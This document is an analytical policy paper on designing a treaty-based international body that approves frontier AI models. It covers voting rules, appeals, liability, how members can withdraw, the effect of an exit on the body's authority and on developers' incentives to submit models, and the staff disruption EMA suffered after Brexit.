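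The compact also protects large members without giving them extra votes. Before the full commission considers a standard, two-thirds of a 14-seat management committee (10 votes) must approve it. The six members with the largest markets each have a seat on the committee, so together they can block a standard. In the full commission, every member has one vote, and small states can block what the large ones want.

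Countries A to F could create a committee of four, with permanent seats for A and B and two seats that rotate among the other four countries. If a standard needed three of the four votes, A couldn't block it alone, but A and B could together. Standards that passed would then go to all six members. C, D, E and F would find this easier to accept than votes weighted by revenue, and it would remove the veto that A would have under a two-thirds weighted vote.

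A developer also needs somewhere to appeal. In the EU, a company can challenge the Commission's decision on a medicine in the General Court, while complaints about EASA's decisions go to its Board of Appeal before they reach the court. An insurer whose product the American commission rejects has 30 days to appeal to a review panel. It can also ask a court to review whether the commission acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, but only a court in the place where the commission has its main office. If an AI treaty copied this rule, judges in the host state would rule on refusals that bound every other member. A joint court would be fairer but would take years to set up.

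Delay would be a problem in either court. A judgment that takes a year is useless to a developer that expects to sell its model for 180 days. Judges could suspend a refusal while they considered the case, but if they were wrong, they would have allowed the release of a dangerous model. It would be safer to keep the refusal in force, hear urgent cases within weeks and pay compensation if the body had acted unlawfully.

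The compact lets a company appeal the refusal of its product, but sets out no similar appeal against the approval of a product. Someone who thinks the commission was too lenient can challenge the general standard within 30 days of its adoption, and the commission can reconsider its own approvals. For frontier models, a mistaken approval may do more harm than a mistaken refusal, so an outvoted member should also be able to appeal, perhaps with a short deadline to keep it from using the courts to delay a rival's product.

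### Liability and immunity

Compensation could easily exceed what the body can pay. If a court found that the body in the example had refused a model unlawfully and awarded the developer €90 million, the award would be one and a half times the body's annual budget of €60 million. If the members shared the bill in proportion to their contributions, A would pay €31.5 million and F €4.5 million. Without a rule requiring this, the developer might get very little. When the International Tin Council ran out of money in 1985, its creditors sued the member governments, and Britain's highest court held that the members were not liable for its debts.

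The insurance commission is likewise responsible for its own liabilities. Its staff are immune from claims over their official work unless they caused harm through intentional or "willful and wanton" misconduct. The commission must defend them in court and pay any damages. Evaluators at an AI body would need similar protection, or they might approve a doubtful model to avoid a lawsuit from a rich developer. The body could cap the compensation it pays to developers, though a very low cap would leave a company with little remedy against a biased refusal.

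People harmed by an approved model should still be able to sue its developer. The compact preserves state-law claims for breach of contract and injury, and the powers of state attorneys general, even when the commission has approved a product. A treaty on AI could include the same rule. Otherwise, developers might use approval as a defence in court, which would put pressure on the body to grant it.

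An international body needs some immunities that an interstate commission doesn't. Its premises, computers and records should be off limits to the host state's police, who might otherwise seize a foreign company's unreleased model under a local warrant. The members also have to exempt the body's work from their export controls. If A kept the power to stop its companies from sharing models with foreigners, as the United States did in June 2026, an evaluator from C could break A's law by doing the job the treaty assigned her.

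### Trade secrets and classified findings

Trade secrets are the easier problem, because regulators already handle them. The American insurance commission keeps insurers' trade secrets out of its public records. State regulators generally have to give it the information it needs, even if state law makes that information confidential, except for privileged records. Anything confidential that the commission passes to a state regulator stays confidential. An AI treaty could add criminal penalties for leaks in all six countries. Those penalties would matter more for AI than for insurance, because a stolen model is worth far more than a draft policy.

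Classified findings are harder to share, because the home state may refuse to show every member the results of its tests for weapons capabilities. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that the British and EU institutions work separately on evaluations that need very sensitive information or access to models, while sharing methods and tools in other areas. Institutions that work separately can still rely on each other's findings, but a joint decision requires the other members to vote on evidence they haven't seen.

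A treaty could require each country to name a few people with security clearance who may read the classified results at a secure site. They would tell their governments only their conclusions, such as whether the model had crossed the agreed threshold and how certain the evaluators were. E and F might have no one with the necessary expertise, so they could ask another member's expert to read the material for them, which would at least give them a second opinion from outside the home state.

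The developer needs to know the case against its model too, or it can't mount a serious appeal. In *Kadi*, a 2013 case about a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen, the EU's Court of Justice held that judges may examine secret evidence that the affected person can't see. If the authorities won't show the evidence even to the judges, the court has to decide without it. Under the same rule, A could keep its weapons tests secret from the court, but the court would probably overturn a refusal that depended on them.

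## How can a member leave, and how often do governments do it?

A member of a shared approval body for AI models would normally leave by giving notice under the founding treaty, and would remain bound until the notice period ended. It could also keep its seat and stop cooperating. Formal withdrawals have been rare, at three or four a year across all international organisations. But the United States, where most frontier developers are based, has announced many exits since 2025.

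### The law of withdrawal

The general rules for leaving a treaty are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. However, it accepts much of the convention as customary law, which binds countries that haven't joined. The founders of an AI body could replace most of these rules with their own.

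Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO 1980) gives a country two ways to leave a treaty. It can follow the treaty's own exit clause, or leave at any time if all the other parties consent. Suppose the six-member treaty requires a year's notice. F could still leave next week if A to E agreed, and they might, since F accounts for only 4% of member-market revenue. The other members would be much less willing to release A.

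If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties forbids withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A country with such a right must give at least twelve months' notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause, and the UN Human Rights Committee concluded that it couldn't. A member that wanted to leave an AI body could argue that governments can end cooperation between regulators, even if they can't end human rights obligations. If another member objected, they would have to negotiate, and after twelve months without a solution either side could start a conciliation procedure, but by then developers would have replaced the models that caused the dispute.

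A government that wants to leave quickly might invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must radically transform their remaining duties. A sudden jump in AI capabilities would probably fail this test, because governments would have founded the body expecting such jumps.

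Under Article 55, a treaty doesn't end just because its membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force. If the AI body could open only once its members accounted for half of the revenue, C to F couldn't have opened it by themselves, but they would still be bound to it after A and B left.

Article 68 lets a country revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect, so a country can use notice to bargain. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) describes how Donald Trump moved to leave the Universal Postal Union in 2018, negotiated lower costs for the United States and then decided to stay before the waiting period ended. Member A could likewise give notice, demand a more lenient danger threshold and stay if it got one. During a one-year notice period, the body would rule on roughly 24 applications, and A could vote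 on all of them.

Article 70 releases a departing country from future duties but preserves the rights, obligations and legal situations created by carrying out the treaty. It would still owe any contributions that were due before it left. The rule is less clear about developers' approvals, because it protects the legal situation "of the parties", and a developer is not a party.

### What existing exit clauses require

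Exit clauses differ most in how long a country has to wait. The last row shows the Vienna Convention's default.

| Agreement | Notice | Reasons | Debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Treaty, Article 50 | Two years, unless an exit agreement sets another date or all members extend the period | None | Left to negotiation |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article X | Three months | The "extraordinary events" that endanger the country's supreme interests | Not mentioned |
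| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court | One year | None | Earlier financial obligations remain |
| UNESCO constitution | Until 31 December of the following year | None | Earlier financial obligations remain |
| International Monetary Fund agreement | None | None | The Fund and the country settle their accounts |
| No clause, if Article 56 allows withdrawal | At least twelve months | Required in the notice | Earlier obligations remain |

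Britain gave notice under Article 50 in March 2017 and left in January 2020, after several extensions. Until then it kept most of its membership rights, although it couldn't take part in the other governments' discussions about its exit. In an AI body, a two-year notice period would give the others time to replace A's evaluators, but it would also let A keep voting on its competitors' models while preparing to leave.

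The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a country to give a reason for leaving, but each country judges for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger. Under a similar clause, A could claim that the refusal to approve its best model threatened its security, and the other members couldn't overrule it. North Korea also found a way to shorten the notice period. It gave notice in March 1993, suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect, and announced in January 2003 that only one day was left. If an AI treaty allowed this, A could do the same and remain able to leave at one day's notice for years.

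Founders accept exit clauses partly because some countries wouldn't join without them. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that, among organisations created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where they need unanimity. A country that expects to lose votes wants to be able to leave, and the countries of Eastern Europe successfully demanded an exit clause when they joined the EU. C, D, E and F would have the same reason to ask for one. The clause could help them even if they never used it, because A and B would know that these four could leave.

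But exit clauses can undermine organisations whose benefits reach everyone, according to Daßler and colleagues. An AI body would partly fit this description. Only members would have access to the common market, but blocking the release of a dangerous model would protect other countries too. A government might therefore expect to keep some of that protection after leaving.

### Leaving faster under domestic law

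A notice period is a commitment to other countries, but a government's officials follow domestic orders. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), President Trump told all departments to take "immediate steps" to leave 66 bodies "as soon as possible". He set no later date for bodies with a notice period. For UN entities, he defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding to the extent that the law permits, which officials can often do without waiting for a treaty to expire.

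The American constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but doesn't specify who can end one. In 1979, members of Congress challenged President Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without settling who had that power. In 2017, by contrast, Britain's Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed an act of Parliament before they could give notice under Article 50 to leave the European Union. The same year, a South African court found the government's notice to leave the International Criminal Court invalid because parliament hadn't approved it, and the government revoked the notice.

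In the six-member body, A's parliament could repeal its ban on unapproved models with ten months of its notice period left. A would be breaking the treaty, but its courts would normally apply the new law, and developers there could release models without approval. If A's president instead withdrew from the treaty and parliament kept the ban, developers would still need approval from a body their country had left.

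### Partial exit

A member can do much of the same damage without giving notice, most simply by stopping its payments. Under the UN Charter, a country loses its General Assembly vote once its arrears equal two years of contributions. If the AI body had the same rule, A could fall almost €42 million behind, or 70% of the body's annual budget, before losing its vote.

A government can also remain a member but withdraw its staff or block appointments. France withdrew its forces from NATO's integrated military command in 1966 but stayed in the alliance, and didn't rejoin the command until 2009. The United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges at the World Trade Organization, and since December 2019 there haven't been enough of them to hear a case. A could recall its evaluators or block the appointment of the AI body's director. It could also ask its developers to withhold their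 models, as the White House reportedly did over British testing.

Some treaties allow members to opt out of particular decisions. Norway objected to the whaling moratorium of 1982, so the ban doesn't bind it, and it still hunts whales commercially as a member of the International Whaling Commission. An opt-out can keep a dissatisfied country from leaving. In an AI approval body, though, a member that opted out of a single refusal could allow a dangerous model to be sold.

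A member may also ignore a decision that binds it. Tajikistan didn't arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in October 2025, although the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for him. The court criticised Tajikistan in March 2026, and the country gave formal notice of withdrawal on 20 November, according to Israel National News' *Trump's campaign against ICC gains Momentum as Tajikistan moves to leave* (2026). Tajikistan will remain a member until November 2027.

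Other members may not know how to respond to a boycott. All 193 UN members must undergo a regular review of their human rights record, but in November 2026 the United States stayed away for the second year running. Texas Public Radio's *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running* (2026) reports that no other country has ever missed its review twice. Human rights groups wanted the UN to go ahead anyway, while insiders feared that a review without the country concerned would encourage others to stay away. The UN postponed the decision until early 2027. If A boycotted the assessment of one of its own companies' models, the AI body would face the same choice, with only 30 days to decide.

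Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if a country seriously breaches a treaty, the other members can suspend or end the treaty in their relations with that country, but only by unanimous agreement. If A stopped sharing models, B to F would all have to agree, so A could avoid collective suspension by keeping the support of one of them. But a member particularly affected by the breach could suspend the treaty between itself and A without the others' consent.

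### How often governments withdraw

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's dataset covers 198 countries and 534 organisations, and records 488 exits since 1914. About 80% were withdrawals, and the rest were suspensions by other members. They count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or about 3.6 a year. The data come mainly from news reports, which may have missed some quiet departures from obscure bodies. The count also leaves out partial exits, so it understates how often governments stop cooperating.

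*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) counts each organisation once for every year it existed between 1909 and 2014. At least one member announced its withdrawal in 1.4% of those organisation-years. If that risk stayed constant, an organisation would have about a 13% chance of at least one such announcement in its first ten years. The risk of a particular country leaving is lower, since most organisations have many members.

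Countries are more likely to leave when they are dissatisfied and their preferred policies have moved away from those of the other members. Declining powers are also more likely to leave because they can expect to have less bargaining power later, while rising powers have a reason to wait. These findings fit the view that withdrawal is usually a last attempt to change an organisation after votes and diplomacy have failed. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave.

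Most withdrawals involve one country's complaint about one organisation, but a powerful state's departure makes others more likely to follow. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight countries, including France, Belgium and New Zealand, left over the next five years. They may have been following Britain or may have shared its complaints.

Nationalism and populism don't consistently predict withdrawal in this dataset. The 2024 article cites one study that found more withdrawals from organisations with greater authority and another that found no relationship. This disagreement matters for an AI body because it would be able to stop a company from selling its most valuable product, a power few international organisations have.

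About half of the countries that withdraw eventually return, according to the 2026 brief. The earlier article puts the share at 40%. Even a fairly quick return could be slow compared with the pace at which AI models are replaced. The United States left UNESCO in 2018 and rejoined in 2023. In those five years, a developer that sold each model for 180 days would have gone through about ten models. The United States has since announced that it will leave again on 31 December 2026.

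### The American exits of 2026

The January memorandum covers 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 UN entities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or contrary to American interests. He was still reviewing other bodies.

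Sixty-six departures would equal more than 18 years of withdrawals at the old worldwide rate. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that only a handful of the 66 are formal intergovernmental organisations, and that the United States belongs to about 90 such organisations. Most of the other non-UN bodies are forums, funds and programmes that their dataset wouldn't include. The United States isn't a member of some of the UN entities, including the United Nations University, which published the brief.

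"A handful" may be too low. The list includes the International Renewable Energy Agency, which seems to meet the paper's definition because it has a founding treaty, a secretariat and regular meetings. The paper names four other formal organisations on the list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization. Even if the United States left only those four, that one order would lead to as many withdrawals as the whole world makes in a normal year.

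The United States also moved to leave the Group of States against Corruption (GRECO), a Council of Europe body whose members review one another's safeguards. It gave notice on 28 September 2026 after 26 years as a member. Only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026). Daitzman's *The Death of International Oversight* reports that American membership will end on 31 December, about three months after the notice.

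The State Department objected to the annual contribution and saw no "tangible benefits to US national security", according to Gulf News' *Council of Europe calls US a ‘valuable contributor’ as it exits GRECO*. It preferred to fight corruption with sanctions, visa restrictions and targeted aid. In 2023, GRECO had made 15 recommendations to the United States, including stricter conflict-of-interest rules for presidents. Daitzman writes that GRECO asked for a progress report by June 2025 but has published no assessment since. No direct evidence shows that the recommendations caused the withdrawal. But the United States left even though GRECO couldn't force it to change any law, so making a shared AI body's findings advisory wouldn't be enough to prevent an American exit.

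### Whether the old rate still applies

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas maintain that withdrawals are not increasing, but their count ends in 2022, so it can't show whether the pattern has changed since. They also show that withdrawals have come in waves. Many countries left organisations in 1935–1940, around the start of the Second World War, and in 1949–1952, when the Soviet Union and its allies left several global bodies. In a summary of their book *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), they wrote that a sharp increase would break with the usual pattern but resemble those earlier upheavals. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), they acknowledged that future exits might differ from past ones.

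Exits from the International Criminal Court have clearly accelerated. Israel National News reported that seven of its 125 members are in the process of leaving. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced their departures in 2025. Chad, Venezuela, Nauru and Tajikistan followed after the United States, which isn't a member, began a campaign against the court in July 2026. Tajikistan had its own dispute with the court, so American pressure may not explain every case. But an AI body could face similar pressure if a powerful country refused to join and urged smaller members to leave.

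For C, D, E and F, the old rate, adjusted upward for the current upheaval, is a reasonable starting point. It is a poor guide for A if A resembles the United States, which has left or begun to leave several organisations in two years. A's interests would also differ from the other members', because they would mostly be voting on models built by A's companies.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that the United States has stayed in the large organisations where it has the most power, such as the UN (where it can veto Security Council decisions) and the World Bank (where it has the largest share of votes). A veto might also keep A in the AI body, if the other members were willing to grant one.

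## What happens to the body's authority when a member leaves?

A member's exit can weaken a shared approval body in three ways. The body's refusals stop applying in the leaver's territory, the remaining members may lack the votes to decide anything, and developers may lose their reason to submit models. In the six-member example, developers would still have a strong reason to submit after A left, unless A forbade them to.

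### Legal reach

Suppose A leaves and repeals its ban on unapproved models. The body's refusals now apply only in B to F, which account for 60% of revenue across the original members' markets. Developers can sell refused models in A, and attackers there can use them against targets in B. The body's power to prevent harm therefore falls by more than the 40% drop in the revenue it covers.

A government can quickly take back such power, as Russia did in 2015 with the Interstate Aviation Committee. Former Soviet republics had set up the committee in 1991, but its founding documents didn't specify its powers. Russia granted them by government decree in 1994, according to *Сокращение полномочий Межгосударственного авиационного комитета в России* (2015), a client note from the law firm Debevoise. After that, an aircraft type needed the committee's certificate before it could operate in Russia.

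On 4 November 2015 the Interstate Aviation Committee suspended its certificate for two generations of the Boeing 737, one of the most widely used aircraft in Russia. The dispute went back to a 2013 crash in Kazan. The committee said its tests had not shown that the controls failed, but Rosaviatsia, Russia's air transport agency, blamed the design of the controls without restricting flights. The committee said it would restore the certificate once Rosaviatsia and the US Federal Aviation Administration confirmed that the aircraft was safe. Rosaviatsia let the 737s keep flying despite the suspension.

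Twenty-four days later, a new decree took certification away from the committee and gave its functions to Rosaviatsia and two ministries. Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev said that Russia had in effect assigned those functions to the committee voluntarily, TASS reported. Debevoise treats the 737 decision as the trigger, but there was also a grievance from 2013, when Aeroflot couldn't put new Boeing 777s into service on time because the committee hadn't certified them.

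Russia's exit was partial, since it stayed in the committee for accident investigations. The committee also kept working for its other members. Days after the decree, it issued a certificate for an Airbus helicopter that was valid in ten countries, still including Russia, according to Russian Aviation's *AR IAC issued the type certificate for Airbus Helicopters H225* (2015). Certification of aircraft manufacturers moved to Rosaviatsia only in April 2017, according to Tatarstan's Ministry of Industry and Trade.

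Russian manufacturers bore much of the burden. The Moscow Times reported in *Russian State Reshuffle Jeopardizes Key Sukhoi Export Deal* (2017) that the EU refused Rosaviatsia's export documents because it thought the agency lacked the necessary legislation, and that companies had to get certificates from both Rosaviatsia and the committee. In January 2018 Rosaviatsia signed a working agreement with EASA, the EU's aviation agency. According to FlightGlobal, Rosaviatsia presented the agreement as European recognition of the new system.

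The agreement didn't solve the problem. A year later, AIN's *Incongruent Rules Threaten EASA Certification of Russian Jets* (2019) reported that several older agreements had lost their value because Russian and European rules now differed. Russian manufacturers would have to repeat about two-thirds of their flight tests to satisfy EASA. For the new MC-21 airliner, flights with European inspectors aboard could rise from 40–60 to more than 300.

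A's developers could face a similar problem. A new regulator in A might approve their models quickly, but its approvals would have no effect in B to F until those countries chose to trust it. The pressure on A could be stronger than the pressure on Russia, because B to F are both the remaining members and the markets that A's developers want to reach, whereas the EU never belonged to the aviation committee.

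### Votes and quorum

The remaining members also have to be able to make decisions without A. Suppose the treaty requires two-thirds of a vote weighted by revenue. With A gone, the members could recalculate the weights so that they add up to 100% again:

| Member | Weight before A leaves | Weight after A leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | none |
| B | 25% | 41.7% |
| C | 15% | 25% |
| D | 10% | 16.7% |
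| E | 6% | 10% |
| F | 4% | 6.7% |

B now has more than a third of the vote, which gives it the veto A used to have. B and C together have exactly two-thirds and can outvote the other three. C, D, E and F might have joined partly because A and B would keep each other in check, and A's exit would remove that protection.

A treaty that kept the original weights would cause a worse problem. B to F would have 60% of the weight between them and could never reach two-thirds, even if they all agreed. If models needed a vote in favour before they could go on sale, the body could not approve any new model. Requiring a quorum of members with two-thirds of the revenue would have the same effect, because the remaining five could not hold a valid meeting.

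The treaty that created Europe's Unified Patent Court avoids this problem. Most decisions of the court's administrative committee need three-quarters of the member states "represented and voting" (*Agreement on a Unified Patent Court*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2013), so a country that has left no longer counts. But the treaty depended on Britain in other ways, which caused trouble when Britain withdrew in 2020.

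Twenty-five EU countries set up the court to settle disputes over the infringement and validity of European patents. Its central division was to sit in Paris, with sections in London and Munich. The treaty could take effect only after 13 countries had ratified it, including the three with the most European patents in force in the year before the signing, which were Germany, France and Britain.

Britain ratified the treaty in 2018 and withdrew with immediate effect on 20 July 2020, before the treaty came into force. Solloway (2020), a junior business minister, told Parliament that belonging to a court that applied EU law was inconsistent with the government's aim of becoming "an independent self-governing nation". Solloway left the remaining countries to decide what to do with the court.

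The treaty's ratification rule didn't name Britain, and the treaty defined a member state as a member of the EU, so the remaining countries could argue that the EU country with the next-highest number of patents had taken Britain's place. That argument was harder to make for a separate protocol, which would let preparations begin early, because it named the United Kingdom. In October 2021 the countries' preparatory committee backed a declaration that the protocol should follow the main treaty's rule, according to Kluwer Patent Blog's *Member States will sign Declaration to clear way for preparatory phase Unified*.

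Readers of the blog objected that the solution interpreted "the United Kingdom" as "Italy" and didn't explain what to do about London. Kluwer Patent Blog's *UPC four reasons on why the PPA is not legally in force* (2022) argued that the protocol still lacked legal force after Austria had also ratified it.

The court still opened in June 2023. The members hadn't agreed on a replacement for London, so Paris and Munich temporarily shared its work (Ercoli, 2024). The administrative committee then amended the treaty to name Milan, where a section opened on 27 June 2024, according to the Unified Patent Court's *Opening of the Milan (IT) section of the central division* (2024). Milan initially received fewer fields of technology than the treaty had given London. Eighteen countries had ratified the treaty by the time the Milan section opened.

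The court opened almost three years after Britain withdrew, but Britain caused only part of the delay. Germany's constitutional court also held up the project by ruling in March 2020 that the law needed for German ratification was unconstitutional, according to Mewburn Ellis, a firm of patent attorneys.

The precedent suggests that a shared institution can survive the loss of one of its most important members, even when its founding documents assume that member's participation. But Britain left before the court had heard a case, so there were no judgments to undo. The court also doesn't need British cooperation to decide whether a French company has infringed a German patent, whereas the AI body would still need models from A.

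### Why developers would still submit

The body's practical power depends on access to customers. A developer that cares only about profit will submit a model if

s × V × (1 − d/L) > c

V is the model's worldwide profit over its commercial life, and s is the share of that profit earned in member markets. The review takes d days, the model's commercial life is L days, and c is the cost of submitting. The product s × V is the profit that member markets would yield if sales could start immediately. Multiplying it by (1 − d/L) subtracts the profit lost during the review. This assumes that profit arrives at a steady rate and that members strictly enforce their ban on unapproved models.

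Suppose a model would earn €2 billion worldwide, 60% of it in the six member countries. The review takes 30 days out of a commercial life of 180. Access to the member markets is then worth

0.6 × €2bn × (1 − 30/180) = €1.0bn.

If submitting costs €20 million, the developer has a very strong reason to do it. This calculation uses slightly less favourable assumptions than the earlier timetable, which gave the model 180 days on sale after the review and would make access worth €1.03 billion.

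Now A leaves. It accounted for 40% of member-market revenue, so if profits follow revenue, s falls from 0.6 to 0.36. Access is worth €0.6 billion, still 30 times the cost. The table shows what happens if more members leave:

| Remaining members | Share of worldwide profit (s) | Value of access |
|---|---|---|
| A to F | 0.60 | €1.0bn |
| B to F | 0.36 | €0.6bn |
| C to F | 0.21 | €0.35bn |
| F alone | 0.024 | €0.04bn |

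Even F's market alone would be worth twice the cost of submitting, so the body could lose most of its territory before developers stopped applying for a model this profitable. An exit matters more for less profitable models. With all six members, submission pays for any model that would earn more than €40 million worldwide. If A leaves, the threshold rises to about €67 million. Developers of models that would earn between those two amounts would either keep them out of the remaining markets or try to sell them there without approval.

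The formula leaves out the chance of refusal. If the body approved only one application in ten, access would be worth €60 million on average after A's exit, which is still more than the cost. But a refusal could also put off customers in A and elsewhere, and a developer that expected to be refused might prefer not to apply.

It also leaves out the risk that someone steals the model during testing. If a theft would destroy the whole €2 billion of profit, submission would stop being worthwhile once the developer put the chance of theft above about 29%. That estimate seems far too high for a competent body, though a developer might think differently if the evaluators came from countries backing its rivals.

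Weak enforcement could do more damage than A's departure. Suppose a developer can make half its usual sales in member countries without approval, perhaps by serving customers from abroad. With all six members, its gain from submitting falls from €1.0 billion to €0.4 billion, because it would already earn €0.6 billion without approval. The body would be better off losing A and strictly enforcing the ban in the other five countries, where access would be worth €0.6 billion.

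Some omissions make the formula too pessimistic. A developer that stays out of a market loses more than the profit on one model, since its customers may move to a competitor and not come back. But the first weeks after release may be the most profitable, in which case a 30-day delay costs more than a sixth of the profit. The formula is also of little use for developers that give their models away for download. These developers may earn almost nothing from the models, so the threat of losing customers has little effect.

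### If the home state forbids sharing

The result reverses if A forbids its developers to share models with the body. Access to the markets of B through F is still worth €0.6 billion, but under a criminal ban or an export control a developer has no lawful way to apply, however large those markets are. If A only imposed a fine for each model, the developer would still submit whenever the fine was below €580 million. The reported American request over British testing in 2026 suggests that a home state might not need a formal order to stop submissions.

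A's developers would then forgo €580 million per model, net of the cost of submitting, and B to F would have to do without the models or change their rules. B to F could accept A's own test results, which would mean relying on the country that had just left. They could also waive the approval requirement for A's models, but developers elsewhere would then ask why they still had to submit.

A may hesitate to cut off AI exports completely. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* calls this a "nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. But A could take the milder step of letting its companies sell abroad while forbidding them to share models for testing, which would leave B to F to turn the models away.

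Whether that worked would depend on the five countries staying united. If B let in A's models without a review, a developer would recover €0.3 billion (15% of €2 billion) in that market alone, and companies in C to F would have to compete with companies in B that had better AI. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends that middle powers bargain collectively with AI providers, but warns that this works best when they trust one another and can enforce discipline. It also notes that most EU countries still depend heavily on American cloud services and frontier models, despite their talk of sovereignty.

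The remaining members would have more bargaining power if they had another supplier. Leicht suggests maintaining a joint fallback for European allies, a developer just behind the frontier such as France's Mistral. He doesn't expect such a company to catch up with the leaders, so it would reduce the harm of a cut-off but not eliminate it. In the example, most developers are in A, but a few good ones in B or C could be enough to keep the five countries from giving in immediately.

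### Do organisations survive, and do others follow?

Research on international organisations offers mixed evidence about whether the body would survive. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist at the University of Cambridge, studied more than 500 intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 and found that over a third had ceased to exist. In *What kills international organisations?* (2021), she identifies outside shocks as a leading cause. Organisations that were new, had few members or lacked a central structure were the most likely to disappear, and a six-member AI body would be both new and small.

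Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra found in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (2021) that organisations with large secretariats tended to survive longer. A permanent staff has the expertise to respond to a crisis and good reason to want the organisation to continue. This finding is less reassuring for a body that borrows most of its evaluators from member governments, which can recall them.

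In a 2024 article, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that an organisation was more likely to die after a founding member left. The exit of an economically powerful member did not have this effect, and was if anything associated with survival. One explanation is that the remaining governments and the staff work harder to save an organisation after a prominent departure. A would be both a founder and the strongest member, so the two findings lead to opposite predictions about its exit.

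These are average results from a small number of exits, and few of the organisations had powers like those of the AI body. UNESCO survived the American departures of 1984 and 2018, but it doesn't need American companies to hand over their most valuable products. Survival is also a low standard, since the Interstate Aviation Committee still exists despite losing its authority over aircraft designs in its largest member.

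The danger that other members will follow a powerful state out is better established. An AI body would give B another reason to leave. Once A has left, its companies can use each new model while companies in B wait 30 days for the review. Leicht argues that even small differences in AI capability could decide which companies win in some markets. If he is right, businesses in B would soon press their government to shorten the review or leave the body. B's departure would reduce the value of access from €0.6 billion to €0.35 billion.

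## What happens to its staff, experts and money?

A member that leaves a shared body takes its evaluators and financial contributions with it. If that member hosts the body, the body must also move. When Britain left the EU, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) lost its London seat and some of its best experts. It kept evaluating medicines, but it suspended much of its other work for years and still pays rent on its old offices. The EMA was less exposed to losing a member's contributions, because company fees supplied 89% of its revenue in 2019. The American exit from the World Health Organization (WHO) is a better guide to the effects of losing that money.

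### How EMA replaced its British experts

British experts made up 15% of EMA's expert base and did about 20% of its scientific work, according to a 2017 report cited in *EMA Loses More Than 100 Staffers in Move to Amsterdam, Board Says* (Brennan, 2019). The agency began moving this work elsewhere before Britain left the EU in January 2020. Until the 2016 referendum, the British regulator was appointed lead or second evaluator about 22 times a year. In 2018 it received two such appointments, PharmTech (2018) reported.

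Other countries also had to take over the medicines already on the market that British teams were supervising. EMA's *Annual Report 2019* counts more than 370 of them. The 27 remaining EU members, Iceland and Norway began dividing them up in 2018, and the new teams had full responsibility by 1 July 2019.

The handover worked because EMA had plenty of warning and 29 countries to share the work. It still increased the workload of the other national regulators. In the six-member AI body, five countries would remain to take over A's assessments, and only B has a team as large as A's.

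### Who moved to Amsterdam

Before the EU chose Amsterdam as EMA's new location, 19% of the agency's staff said they wouldn't move there, according to Mezher (2018), in *EMA*. By August 2018 the agency expected to lose about 30%. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA scales back functions* (2018) reported that roughly half of that loss was due to Dutch employment rules, which prevented EMA from keeping 135 short-term staff. In December the agency lowered its forecast to about 25%.

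The workforce shrank by less than that. Brennan reports a fall of 14%, from 897 to 775 by December 2019. EMA (2019) also gives 775. EMA's *Annual activity report 2019* (2020) counts full-time equivalents and shows a drop from 855 to 775 during 2019 alone.

Turnover was much higher than these totals show. In 2019, 199 people left and 123 joined, according to the same report, although EMA's annual report puts the loss at 159. Of those who left, 82% resigned. On the higher count, nearly a quarter of the workforce left in one year, close to the forecast, and new recruits filled more than half of the gap. A new recruit can't immediately replace someone with ten years' experience, so the agency probably lost more expertise than the 14% suggests.

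The move also took longer than the official date implies. EMA closed its London offices on 1 March 2019, but by June only 464 of its 776 staff had moved to the Netherlands. The other 312 were teleworking from London, according to Agence Europe's *European Medicines Agency is having difficulty continuing its activities*. The agency spent most of the year in a temporary building and moved again in January 2020.

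### What EMA stopped doing

The *European Medicines Agency Brexit Preparedness Business Continuity Plan* (2017) sorted all of EMA's work into three categories to decide what to drop first. The highest category covered urgent safety problems, applications for new medicines, legal duties and work that brought in fees. Strategic projects such as writing guidelines came second. Internal support came last and would be cut first. If the agency had to choose between a purely legal obligation and protecting health, it would protect health.

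| Phase | Start | Main cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2017 | Two audits postponed, half of the translations not about particular medicines, a quarter of governance and support work, a new web portal |
| 2 | 2018 | Planned further cuts to support work, then to medium-priority projects |
| 3 | October 2018 | Most guidelines, work on harmonising international rules, most meetings with outside groups, new releases of clinical trial data (from August), working parties not about particular medicines (from November) |
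| 4 | January 2019 | Most phase 3 cuts continued, with staff concentrated on evaluating and supervising medicines |

The first phase freed people to prepare for Brexit. The later phases mainly dealt with staff losses that recruitment couldn't cover, according to *From relocation towards a business recovery pathway* (Wathion, 2019). EMA originally expected the third phase to end on 30 June 2019, but that month it restarted only a few projects, mostly computer systems and digital administration. Several inspectors' groups and the working parties with patients and health professionals resumed in September.

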